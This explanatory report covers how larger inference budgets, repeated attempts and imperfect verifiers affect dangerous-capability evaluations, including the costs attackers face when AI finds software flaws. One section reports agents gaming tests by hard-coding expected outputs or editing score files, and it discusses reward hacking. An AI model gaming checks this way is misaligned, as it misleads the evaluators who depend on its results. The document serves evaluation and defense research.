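Some of these data come from an earlier test that AISI ran with Irregular, a company that evaluates AI security. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that recent models could productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allow. AISI let its agents use up to 50 million tokens per run, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns (rounds of action and response). About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. On average, each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points.

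At the 50-million-token limit, an AISI run cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular's runs cost from under $1 on easier challenges to nearly $100 on a few of the hardest. Evaluation becomes expensive mainly because testers have to run many tasks several times each.

AISI also gives a hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, to illustrate how the token budget could affect a risk assessment.

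#### Cost per success

As the token limit rises, cost per success first falls and then rises. With a very low limit, nearly every run stops before it can succeed, so almost all the money is wasted. With a very high limit, failed runs continue long after the agent has made a fatal mistake or taken a hopeless approach. AISI and Irregular both found this pattern on their difficult challenges.

Suppose 100 runs at a low limit cost $2 each and produce 5 successes, or $40 per success. At a higher limit, they cost $10 each and produce 40 successes, or $25 per success. At a still higher limit, they cost $30 each and produce 50 successes, or $60 per success. The last increase adds 10 successes at an additional $200 each.

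AISI suggests that evaluators choose the budget at the lowest point of this curve. That budget is suitable for estimating what an attacker with many possible targets would pay, since such an attacker can abandon expensive cases. It is less suitable for finding the limit of a model's ability, because a model can solve some tasks only with a larger budget. An attacker who wants one particular target may be willing to pay $200 for a success that would cost $25 on another target.

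#### Longer tasks need more tokens

AISI's July 2026 follow-up, *More compute, more capability*, found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A task that takes a person a minute requires thousands of tokens, and an hour-long task requires millions. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. No model completed The Last Ones, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

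A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete with a given reliability. Estimates of it depend on how many tokens the model can use. For the best models on AISI's hacking tasks, the horizon at 80% reliability rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. Individual tasks varied a lot around the trend, and the data cover only hacking and software engineering.

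Higher spending may affect defensive work differently from hacking. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared how security agents perform at different levels of spending. Success on Cybench's hacking exercises rose with both money and tokens, though unevenly across tasks. On BOTS v1, a test of defensive security work, Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score at a comparatively low cost, and more expensive runs did not necessarily do better.

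### Reach, efficiency and reliability

A newer model can score higher by solving new tasks, by solving familiar tasks with fewer tokens, or by solving them more often. McFadyen and colleagues measured these separately, as reach, efficiency and reliability, on six benchmarks. They left out The Last Ones because it is a single task. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two independent sessions. Efficiency is the number of output tokens it uses to solve a task within its reach, and reliability is the share of sessions in which it solves such a task.

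Reach improved with newer models on all six benchmarks, with the largest gains on FrontierMath and the capture-the-flag tasks. Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench. Efficiency improved on four, with no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. Recent progress has therefore come more from solving additional tasks and solving them consistently than from using fewer tokens. However, AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

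The distinction between reach and reliability depends partly on the small number of sessions. Each model had five sessions on each capture-the-flag task, and a task counted as within reach if the model solved it at least twice. A model that solves a task in 10% of sessions has only an 8% chance of meeting that threshold, while a newer model that solves it in half its sessions has an 81% chance. The improvement would usually appear as new reach, even though the older model could already solve the task occasionally. Requiring two successes protects against flukes, but it also misses rare successes that someone running hundreds of sessions could find.

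### One long session or several short ones

McFadyen and colleagues compared one session with ten sessions that each had a tenth of its token budget. The table shows average success rates at the largest budget tested and the total budget at which ten sessions began to do better than one.

| Benchmark | One session | Ten sessions | Ten overtake one at |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 tokens |
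| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 tokens |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million tokens |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million tokens |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million tokens |

Short sessions work well for questions that a model can answer in one go. A software task may need hundreds of thousands of tokens before the agent makes progress, so splitting a modest budget into ten sessions leaves each one too short. Newer models gained less from splitting the budget, and on FrontierMath three of the six models did worse when it was split.

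Grading errors may account for part of the HealthBench gain. In a sample of answers on which two stronger graders agreed, the original grader overrated 17% by a wide margin and underrated 18%. McFadyen and colleagues argue that such errors cancel out. They do in a simple average, but not when a task counts as solved if any of ten answers passes, because a single overrated answer can then be enough.

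#### Why long sessions stall

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) describes an extreme case in which a mistake at the first step makes the rest of the session useless. If the first step goes right with probability r, one session succeeds with probability at most r, however long it runs. Splitting the budget into b sessions raises that maximum to 1 − (1 − r)^b.

Real models seem to get stuck in a milder way. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) compared parallel and sequential attempts at competition mathematics and programming, using Gemini 2.5 and several open models. Parallel attempts did better for the same number of solutions, even with a perfect verifier choosing the best result from each approach. Adding up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant text did not lower accuracy, so the longer context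 was probably not the cause. The researchers attribute most of the gap to a lack of exploration. Models that could see earlier solutions thought for less time and produced more similar answers. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro submitted the same program on its fifth, seventh and eighth tries, although it received an error from the same test each time.

Without outside feedback, revision can stop even sooner. In *Adaptive Replay Refinement*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) asked small models to correct their own solutions to mathematics problems, and 49% of first revisions changed nothing. Their method started a new solution whenever this happened. But with equal compute, generating fresh solutions and taking the most common answer matched their method on three of five benchmarks and beat it on the other two.

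*The Sequential Edge* (2025) reports the opposite result, with serial reasoning beating parallel reasoning in 43 of 45 comparisons at equal compute. Those comparisons used voting to choose a final answer, so they provide little evidence about cases where a verifier can pick out a single correct attempt among many wrong ones. McFadyen and colleagues' results also suggest that the better method can change with the task and the budget.

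#### When to restart

*When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to find when starting afresh becomes a better use of tokens than continuing. It covers tasks with a continuous score, such as making a program run faster, and uses Elo ratings, which turn the odds of one competitor beating another into a difference in points.

Independent attempts provide the baseline. Suppose one side makes n attempts, the other makes m, and each keeps its best. The best of all n + m attempts is equally likely to be any one of them, so the first side wins with probability n/(n + m). Its odds are n to m, which correspond to an Elo difference of 400 log₁₀(n/m). Making ten times as many independent attempts therefore gives a 400-point advantage on any task where ties don't occur.

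Liu and colleagues ran four agent systems on 14 problems for up to 100 million tokens per session. Several systems initially gained more than 400 Elo points per tenfold increase in tokens, the rate above which continuing a session is better than restarting. At the largest budgets, all four had fallen below that rate in the combined results. On a shape-packing puzzle, the same comparison suggested dividing 100 million tokens among three sessions. The Elo differences imply that the best result from three sessions would beat the result of one long session about 82% of the time and the best result from ten short sessions about 89% of the time. In programming competitions, by contrast, the strongest human contestants kept improving for days and eventually overtook the agents.

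Agents can also work in parallel while sharing what they learn. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, gave groups of agents a shared forum and 12 hours to work on each of 12 tasks. The best of ten 10-agent teams beat the best of 100 independent agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, including the only cybersecurity task. It also beat a single team of 100 agents on all four tasks where the researchers tested one. Sharing raised the average result, and using separate teams kept the benefit of taking the best of several results. On the one task where they tested longer sessions, extending an agent's time from 6 to 12 hours raised its average score only from 52.0 to 52.7 out of 100.

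### What a small budget can buy an attacker

Wei and colleagues tested how much an attacker could improve a hacking agent without a stronger model or outside help. They used an open model with 32 billion parameters on 36 Intercode tasks from a competition for high-school students. A single attempt succeeded 58% of the time on average. The best approach raised this to over 80%, a relative gain of more than 40%, with eight hours of computing on one H100 chip, which cost less than $36.

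Part of that gain comes from having more tries, because the starting figure allows only one. A more informative comparison is between two ways of spending the same budget, which covered either 33 plain attempts or at most 15 attempts in which the model revised its instructions after each failure. Revising the instructions still did better. For tasks like these, a pass@k score from independent attempts can therefore underestimate what an attacker could achieve with the same money. The model is old and the tasks are few and fairly easy, so the size of the gain may not carry over to current agents, which often revise their approach within a session anyway.

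Both approaches require a target that the attacker can reset or copy. Wei and colleagues contrast such targets with stateful environments, where the effects of earlier attempts remain. For example, a login page may lock an account after several wrong passwords, and a defender may notice the failures and respond. Wei and colleagues therefore allowed only one attempt when they modelled stateful environments, and found that under a small budget most of the added risk came from methods that usually need a reset. Hacking exercises that give each attempt a clean copy of the target can overstate how much repeated attempts would help against a live system.

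## What happens when the verifier makes mistakes

Pass@k assumes a perfect verifier, but a real one may accept a wrong answer, which then goes to the person relying on it. How often that happens depends on the success rate p and the false positive rate f, the share of wrong attempts that the verifier accepts.

Suppose the verifier accepts every correct attempt. A given attempt is then correct and accepted with probability p, and wrong but accepted with probability (1 − p)f. Dividing the first by the sum of the two gives the share of accepted attempts that are correct:

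$$\text{share correct}=\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}.$$

| Success rate p | False positive rate f | Accepted attempts that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 91% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 50% |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 9% |

A verifier with a 1% false positive rate works well on tasks that a model usually solves. On a task that the model solves once in a thousand attempts, the same verifier accepts about ten wrong answers for every right one. A verifier therefore has to be most accurate when successes are rare, which is also when repeated sampling is most interesting.

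### More attempts do not make an accepted answer more reliable

The number of attempts does not appear in the formula. Extra attempts make it more likely that the verifier accepts something, but an accepted answer to a given task is no more likely to be right. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, combined the two effects. If a person makes k attempts and picks one of the accepted ones at random, the chance of ending up with a correct answer is

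$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}\left[1-(1-s)^k\right],\qquad s=p+(1-p)f,$$

where s is the chance that the verifier accepts any one attempt. For p = 0.001 and f = 0.01, this gives:

| Attempts | At least one correct (pass@k) | At least one accepted | Chosen answer is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 10.5% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 66.9% | 6.1% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | over 99.9% | 9.1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 9.1% |

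With ten attempts, the faulty verifier does about as well as a perfect one. Iyengar proves that the shortfall after k attempts is at most k × f, so at f = 0.001 it is at most one percentage point for ten attempts. A test with few attempts can therefore make a verifier look harmless even though its errors would dominate at a thousand attempts.

Rejecting correct attempts does much less damage. If the verifier accepts a correct attempt with probability τ, then τp replaces p in the numerator and in the first term of the denominator, and the person needs more attempts before one is accepted. A strict verifier is therefore practical for someone who can make many attempts. Iyengar found this trade-off in software repair, where a language model estimated the probability that each proposed fix was right. With only one attempt per bug, discarding fixes rated below 50% cut the share of bugs repaired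 from 32.5% to 25.1%, because some of the discarded fixes were correct and there were no other attempts to use instead. With four or more attempts, a strict cut-off worked better.

### Evidence from unit tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) gave the first full account of this limit in *The Limits of Inference Scaling through Resampling*. They studied two sets of simple programming tasks, MBPP and HumanEval, which Chen and colleagues had used to test Codex. Each task comes with a few unit tests, and other researchers had later written much more thorough ones. They used the original tests as the verifier and the thorough tests to check which accepted programs were correct. One wrong program was supposed to pick out the positive numbers in a list, but it also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

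Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those the tests accepted. Some models' accepted programs were correct less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o. More attempts could not have closed that gap, because they do not make an accepted program more likely to be correct. Much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks, more than a tenth of the accepted programs were wrong.

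The researchers then asked how many attempts to allow before stopping. They counted an accepted program as a gain of 1 if it was correct and a loss if it was wrong, counted no accepted program as 0, and ignored the cost of computing. When the loss was 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in the main comparison. Across their settings, the best limit was often below ten, but for some models it was much higher when the loss was small. The researchers could not explain why models differed so much.

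Stopping early can be best because tasks differ in difficulty. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified version of Llama 3.1 8B's results, in which 58% of tasks are easy (each attempt is correct with probability p = 0.87), 42% are hard (p = 0.13), and the tests accept a quarter of wrong programs. The first program accepted is wrong 16% of the time if it comes on the first attempt, 42% if it comes on the second, and 62% if it comes on the fifth. By the fifth attempt, nearly all the easy tasks are finished, so an accepted program almost always comes from a hard one.

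The low optimum applies to an attacker only if a wrong answer harms the attacker. A software company that ships a hidden bug may suffer serious harm, but an attacker whose faulty program fails unnoticed loses little and can keep trying.

#### Stronger models and the false positive rate

A larger share of accepted answers are wrong when the model is weaker, but the false positive rate f is lower. Iyengar measured f on HumanEval for 17 models and found that it rose with ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Iyengar presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, but they measured a different quantity.

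Both findings can be true. A strong model's mistakes tend to be subtle, so a larger share of them get past the tests, but it makes far fewer mistakes. Suppose the weak model succeeds on 10% of attempts and the strong one on 90%. With the measured values of f, 88% of the weak model's accepted programs are correct, compared with 97% of the strong model's.

An evaluator therefore cannot measure a verifier's error rate with one model and assume it holds for the next. An average error rate can also hide large differences between tasks. When Iyengar ran 80,403 programs from the CodeContests data against the public tests for each problem, the tests had a false positive rate of zero on most problems but passed many wrong programs on a few.

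### Checking accepted answers again

A person who can cheaply test each accepted answer again is not bound by this limit. If m checks make their mistakes independently, each with false positive rate f, a wrong answer survives all of them with probability f^m, and the share of surviving answers that are correct becomes

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f^m}.$$

In the worst case above (p = 0.001, f = 0.01), a second check raises that share from 9% to 91%, and a third raises it to 99.9%.

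A second check can help even if its errors are not fully independent of the first's. It helps whenever, among the answers that passed the first check, it rejects a larger share of the wrong ones than of the right ones. Rerunning the same unit tests does not help, because a wrong program that passed once will pass every time. *VStress* (2026) compared repeated calls with separate verifiers, using verifiers that sometimes change their verdict. Five calls to the same verifier raised balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on right and on wrong answers, only from 71.9% to 72.2%. Seven verifiers with largely separate sources of error reached 80.7%, but they gave a verdict in only about 55% of cases.

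Different language models do not always make independent errors when they check answers. Iyengar studied eight models judging answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and found that a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the models. Taking the majority of nine calls, each to a randomly chosen judge, raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5% and of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. When acceptance of wrong answers rises by a larger proportion, as it did here, extra calls make an accepted answer less reliable. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same procedure cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and added 4.8 percentage points to final accuracy with 64 attempts.

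The second test also has to be affordable. Let c be the cost of one attempt and its first check, and C the cost of a second test that makes no mistakes. Then

$$\text{cost per success}=\frac{c+C\,[\,p+(1-p)f\,]}{p}.$$

If each attempt costs $1 (c) and succeeds with probability 0.001 (p), and the first check wrongly passes 1% of failures (f = 0.01), a $20 second test brings the cost per success to about $1,220. With no false positives it would be $1,020, so the verifier's mistakes add only about a fifth. If the second test costs $10,000, perhaps because it requires laboratory work, the false positives raise the cost per success from $11,000 to about $111,000. The limit that Stroebl and colleagues describe is therefore a modest extra expense when a reliable final test is cheap, but a serious obstacle when it is expensive. Trying an attack on the real target may be the most reliable test, but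 a failed try can alert the defender.

### Majority voting

When a question has no usable verifier, a common substitute is to ask the model many times and take the most frequent answer. As the number of attempts grows, this method converges on the answer the model is most likely to give, which may be wrong.

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 20% of the time, one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, and various other wrong answers the rest of the time. A vote among a thousand attempts will almost certainly pick the wrong answer, so it does worse than a single attempt. If no wrong answer came up more than 15% of the time, the right answer would almost certainly win the vote. Bay and Yearick prove that, as the number of attempts grows, the accuracy of voting over a set of questions approaches the share of questions whose most common answer is correct.

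They measured this ceiling by giving a very small model, Llama-3.2-1B, 256 attempts at each MATH-500 problem. At least one attempt was correct on 88% of the problems, but voting chose a correct answer on only 45% and barely improved after 64 attempts. The gap is often smaller when the model is strong for the task. *From Discovery to Decision* (2026) found a gap of 3 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on GSM8K with 1,024 attempts.

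Voting works even less well when a task has many valid answers, because the correct attempts split the vote. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) compared voting with selection by a program that checks answers to questions about cause and effect. For the two models with additional training, voting stopped improving after 16 attempts, while selection by the checker was still improving at 32. Two working programs for the same task are rarely identical, so simple voting is little use for choosing among them.

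Asking the model to judge its own answers may not help. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) looked at cases where a small model's judgement differed from the majority and exactly one of the two was right. The judgement was right in only 4% to 33% of those cases, depending on the model and the set of problems.

### Picking the answer with the highest score

A reward model is trained to score answers by how good they seem. In best-of-N selection, a person generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) works out when a larger N helps and when it does harm.

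Among N attempts, about Np are correct and N(1 − p) are wrong. Best-of-N succeeds if the highest-scoring correct answer outscores the highest-scoring wrong one. As N grows, both maximum scores move into the upper tails of their distributions, so the outcome depends less on average scores and more on rare extremes. The researchers use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes such maxima, to identify three regimes. The last column of the table gives the condition for each regime when both sets of scores are normally distributed.

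| Which answers dominate the highest scores | Accuracy as N grows | Condition for normally distributed scores |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Approaches 100% | Correct answers' scores vary more, or vary equally and have a higher average |
| Wrong answers | Approaches 0% | Wrong answers' scores vary more, or vary equally and have a higher average |
| Neither | Settles at an intermediate value | The two distributions are identical |

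Accuracy can rise before it falls. If correct answers have the higher average score but wrong answers' scores vary more, a few extra attempts help and very many do harm. Let D be the correct answers' lead in average score, and V the amount by which the wrong answers' standard deviation exceeds that of the correct ones. The two maxima then draw level at roughly

$$N^{*}\approx e^{D^2/(2V^2)}.$$

If correct answers score 2 points higher on average than wrong ones, with standard deviations of 1 for correct answers and 1.5 for wrong ones, N* is about 3,000. If the wrong answers' standard deviation is 2 instead, N* is about 7.

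This approximation leaves out p, which matters a lot when successes are rare. At p = 0.001, a thousand attempts contain about one correct answer and 999 wrong ones. Even if both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 1, the best wrong answer will typically score about 3.2 points above the wrong answers' average, and the correct answer only 2 points above it. A wrong answer will usually score highest, although the theory predicts success for a large enough N. A reward model that ranks ordinary answers well may therefore be unable to find a one-in-a-thousand success.

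Yano and colleagues tested the theory on real scores by applying six reward models to the attempts that Brown and colleagues had published, which included 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and model. In 71% of cases, correct answers had a higher average score but wrong answers' scores varied more, which should eventually lower accuracy. Overall accuracy still kept rising with more attempts. With one reward model, it rose from 33.5% at 32 attempts to 39.5% at 8,192. The decline must often begin after 8,192 attempts, or never happen because real scores do not follow a normal distribution closely enough.

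In the cases that the researchers classed as reward hacking, where wrong answers get high scores, accuracy with the same reward model fell from 15.7% to 4.9%. Some of that fall probably reflects how they selected the cases. As a remedy, they propose estimating N* from the scores alone and stopping after that many attempts. At the largest budget, this used 28% fewer attempts and barely changed overall accuracy.

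How well a score works also varies with the subject. Iyengar found that picking the answer with the highest combined score from a set of reward models and judges gave 86% to 93% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with about 81% when judges only accepted or rejected answers. On GPQA, the same method was about 43% accurate, worse than a single call to one judge. Scoring can also be combined with voting: in *Putting the Value Back in RL* (2025), weighting each answer's vote by its score beat both plain voting and best-of-N on competition mathematics with eight or more attempts.

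### Lucky guesses

A verifier that only compares the final answer with an answer key will also accept lucky guesses. On a question with four options, a model that guesses at random is right a quarter of the time. The probability that at least one of ten independent guesses is right is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%. Suppose a model knows the answers to 30 of 100 such questions and guesses the rest. Its expected pass@1 is 47.5%, and its expected pass@10 is 96%. A model that repeats the same guess on every attempt would gain nothing from the extra attempts, so two models that know the same answers could get very different pass@10 scores.

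Open-ended questions are safer, but an answer that is hard to guess in one attempt may be far too easy to guess in the number of attempts that matter here. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 and every value is equally likely, a single guess is right one time in a thousand. A model that guesses 100 times will find the answer about 10% of the time, and one that guesses 10,000 times will almost always find it. Evaluators can compare a model's success rate on each question with the rate expected from guessing, or require the model to show working that they can check.

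Whether a lucky guess should count depends on what the test is for. A guessed answer to an exam question is useless to someone without the answer key, because they cannot tell it from the wrong guesses. But a guessed password opens the account just as well as a stolen one, so pass@k should count lucky successes on tasks of that kind.

### Agents that exploit flaws in a test

An agent can sometimes pass a test without doing the task. It might write a program that returns the expected outputs for the test cases and fails on everything else, or change the files that record its score. These attempts are wrong answers that the verifier accepts, so they raise f in the accepted-answer formula. A rare exploit is also likely to turn up when the agent gets many attempts.

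f may change when an agent learns from earlier rejections, because feedback that helps it correct a mistake can also help it find out what the test fails to check. Stroebl and colleagues warn that models trained on feedback from imperfect verifiers may also learn to exploit the verifier's weaknesses instead of solving the task.

Stricter tests reduce the problem but can change the result a lot. *RECREATIONWORLD* (2026), a study from Alibaba, gave agents a running application and asked them to build a copy, which hidden tests then compared with the original. GPT-6 Astra's overall score, which gives credit for partial success, was 58.1%, but it passed every programmatic test on only 2.8% of the 250 tasks. Its pass@k would be much higher if partial copies counted as successes.

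A dangerous-capability evaluation should count a result as a success only if it would work in practice. Evaluators will overestimate the danger if they accept results that don't work, and underestimate it if they reject results that do. They can estimate how many accepted attempts are real by checking a sample by hand or with a separate test. The sample should include successes that came only after many attempts, since those are the most likely to be false.

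## Which dangerous tasks can be checked cheaply

An attacker who makes a thousand attempts has to find out which ones worked. For some tasks, a program can check this in seconds at almost no cost. For others, checking requires a laboratory, a panel of experts or a live victim.

A verifier's usefulness for causing harm therefore depends on more than a low error rate. The attacker pays for a check on every attempt, including the failures, so the price matters too. Slow checks limit how many attempts the attacker can make in a month, and they delay anything the model could learn from a failure. A check on the real target might alert someone, unlike a check on the attacker's own computer. Finally, the attacker has to be able to try again. After failing to crash a copy of a program, the attacker can restart it, but a failed experiment uses up materials, and a failed attempt to deceive someone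 may put that person on guard.

### What checking adds to the cost of a success

Suppose an attempt costs a, checking it costs v, and each attempt succeeds with probability p. The first success takes 1/p attempts on average, and the attacker pays for both the attempt and the check each time. If the verifier makes no mistakes,

$$\text{cost per success}=\frac{a+v}{p}.$$

The table gives the result for attempts that cost $10 each.

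| Success rate p | Free checks | $100 checks | $1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | $10,000 | $110,000 | $1,010,000 |
| 0.01 | $1,000 | $11,000 | $101,000 |
| 0.1 | $100 | $1,100 | $10,100 |

Making attempts cheaper saves little when checks are expensive. If each check costs $1,000 and p = 0.001, free attempts would save only $10,000 out of about $1 million, while raising p to 0.01 would save about $909,000. A more capable model therefore lowers the cost in every domain, but falling prices for running models matter most in domains where checking is nearly free.

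These figures are averages, and an unlucky attacker pays much more. At p = 0.001, the first 1,000 attempts all fail 37% of the time, and the first 3,000 all fail 5% of the time. An attacker who wants a 95% chance of at least one success must budget about $30,000 if checks are free, or about $3 million if each check costs $1,000.

Time can be a tighter limit than money. A computer that needs one minute per check can check 1,000 attempts in about 17 hours, while a laboratory that can run 20 week-long checks at once needs 50 weeks for the same number.

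### Finding flaws in software

Finding software flaws is close to an ideal task for repeated sampling. Many serious flaws are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not touch. A tool called AddressSanitizer stops a running program when it detects such an error, so a crash confirms that the flaw is real.

Security researchers used this kind of check long before language models, in a technique called fuzzing, which feeds a program millions of random inputs to see whether any make it crash. Each attempt takes almost no computation, but a random input is very unlikely to trigger a subtle flaw. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used program for handling video. Automated tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without exposing the problem. An attempt by a language model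 takes far more computation than a random input, but its higher success rate can reduce the total computation needed to find a flaw.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of such a search. The researchers gave the model a program and its source code on an isolated machine and told it, in essence, "Please find a security vulnerability in this program." In a typical attempt, the model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to test the guess. It then either reported a flaw, with a demonstration that triggered it, or reported that it had found none. To stop the attempts from repeating one another, the researchers assigned each one a different file, starting with the files that the model had rated most likely to contain flaws.

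Carlini and colleagues made a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for under $20,000 in total. The most serious result was a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash OpenBSD machines remotely. The run that found it cost under $50, but they point out that this figure only makes sense in hindsight, because nobody can know in advance which run will succeed. The cost of finding the flaw is closer to the cost of the whole search.

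Even $20,000 is only a rough guide to what a similar discovery would cost, because it rests on one success. If every run had the same chance of finding the flaw, one success in 1,000 is compatible with a true rate between about 1 in 40,000 and 1 in 180 (a 95% confidence interval). At $20 per run, the expected cost would then be between $3,600 and $790,000. Anthropic also had a reason to describe a search that found something striking, so finding a flaw this important may well cost more in a typical search. But the same thousand runs also produced several dozen other findings, so the cost per finding of any kind was a few hundred dollars.

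The crash check performed very well. Carlini and colleagues saw no false positives in FFmpeg, where several hundred runs cost roughly $10,000. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced 112 reports of flaws in the Firefox browser, and all of them were real.

However, a crash does not show that a flaw is useful to an attacker. Carlini and colleagues thought the old FFmpeg flaw would be hard to turn into a working attack. In another case, Mythos Preview found a memory error in software that keeps cloud customers' systems separate, but could not produce a working exploit for it. Building an exploit is a separate task with its own success rate. An exploit is also easy to check, because the attacker can run it against a private copy of the target software.

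#### Flaws that do not cause a crash

Many security flaws break a rule specific to one application. Home Assistant, a home-automation program, can unlock the front door when its owner's phone arrives home. Its Android app accepted location updates from any other app on the phone, so a malicious app could fake the owner's arrival without causing a crash.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to make such flaws checkable in *MOBILECYBENCH*. They wrote 495 "probes" for 13 Android applications, small programs that test whether a security rule still holds after an attack. One probe checks whether the phone's recorded location has changed. Because a probe tests a rule rather than a known flaw, it can detect flaws that nobody knew about when it was written.

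Five AI agents attacked each application in several settings, with two runs per setting, and 124 runs set off at least one probe. Each of these successful runs set off a probe written specifically for the application it attacked. Generic probes, which checked for crashes, leaked secrets and altered records, ran in 80 of the successful runs and detected none of the attacks.

Running the agents and building the benchmark turned up 23 previously unreported flaws, 12 of which the applications' maintainers have confirmed so far. Writing the checks took considerable expert labour, but only has to be done once. If the checks cost W to write and help produce n successes, they add W/n to the cost of each success. An attacker may need far fewer checks than an evaluator, since someone who only wants access to a system needs to check only whether they got in.

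### The backlog of AI-found flaws

Defenders would benefit at least as much as attackers if the only task were finding flaws. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give defenders a head start, providing Mythos Preview to large technology companies and maintainers of important software. So far, the project has produced results faster than people can deal with them.

Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes human capacity to validate findings as the bottleneck. In May 2026, outside reviewers had examined 1,900 of 23,019 candidate flaws (Help Net Security, *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*). By 2 November, they had examined 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates in Anthropic's own count and confirmed 6,009 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed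 Valid*, 2026). The number reviewed more than tripled in about five months, but the number of unreviewed candidates still grew by half, from about 21,000 to about 31,600.

Fixes lag further behind. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) notes that Anthropic's public ledger lists only 217 flaws as fixed. Between early September and early November, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 candidate flaws and 15 fixes. VulnCheck, a security company critical of the project, calls this a staggering failure.

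That verdict relies on an incomplete count. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger covers only open-source software, so it omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix in their own products. Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in their own software within a month. VulnCheck itself has traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, about twice the number the ledger lists as fixed.

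It is uncertain how many of the unreviewed candidates are real. Reviewers confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they checked, but these are probably not a random sample. Carlini and colleagues describe sending the most severe findings to human reviewers first. New reviews alone also cannot explain the rise from 91.4% in late August. Confirmed flaws grew by 1,433 while reviewed candidates grew by only 1,368, so Anthropic must have revised some earlier entries.

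The rate also depends on who judges the reports. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, published their responses to 34 reports from Anthropic's new scanning service. By VulnCheck's count, they decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and had not yet assessed nine. A report can describe a real programming mistake that poses no security risk.

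Severity is harder still to check automatically. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that hired experts agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases. But when Help Net Security compared the model's ratings with those of maintainers and independent scorers for 27 published flaws, the model had overstated the severity of 13 and understated that of one. The other scorers agreed with only one of its eight "Critical" ratings. One attack required a privileged credential that an outsider would not normally have, which was hard to determine from the source code.

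After finding a crash, a defender still has to judge whether the flaw matters, write a repair that breaks nothing else, and get users to install it. An attacker can skip most of this and look for one flaw that works, so the backlog is weak evidence that attackers face the same bottleneck. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws, which suggests that most findings are of little use to them. However, defenders learned of these flaws first, and the figure might have been higher if attackers had.

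### Attacks on live, defended networks

On a live network, the defender may notice failed attempts. Suppose this happens with probability d for each failure, and the defender then shuts the attacker out for good. Every attempt ends in success (with probability p), in a noticed failure (with probability (1 − p)d), or in an unnoticed failure, after which the attacker tries again. The probability of ever succeeding is

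$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)d}.$$

An attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed if the defender never notices the failed attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.001, a defender who notices 1% of failures cuts the attacker's chance of ever succeeding to 9%, and one who notices 10% cuts it to 1%, even if the attacker has unlimited money for further attempts. On a copy that the attacker can reset, the same p gives a 63% chance of success within 1,000 attempts.

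An attacker can get around this problem by attacking many organisations or by rehearsing. If the defenders don't warn one another, an attacker with a 9% chance against each organisation would break into about one in 11 and alert the other ten. Rehearsal is possible because much of the software on a company's network is available to anyone, so an attacker can make thousands of attempts on a copy, then try only the successful ones on the real target. If rehearsal raises p to 0.5, the attacker succeeds two times in three even when the defender notices half of all failures. Rehearsal works less well for the parts of a network that outsiders cannot copy, such as its configuration, its passwords and its staff's habits.

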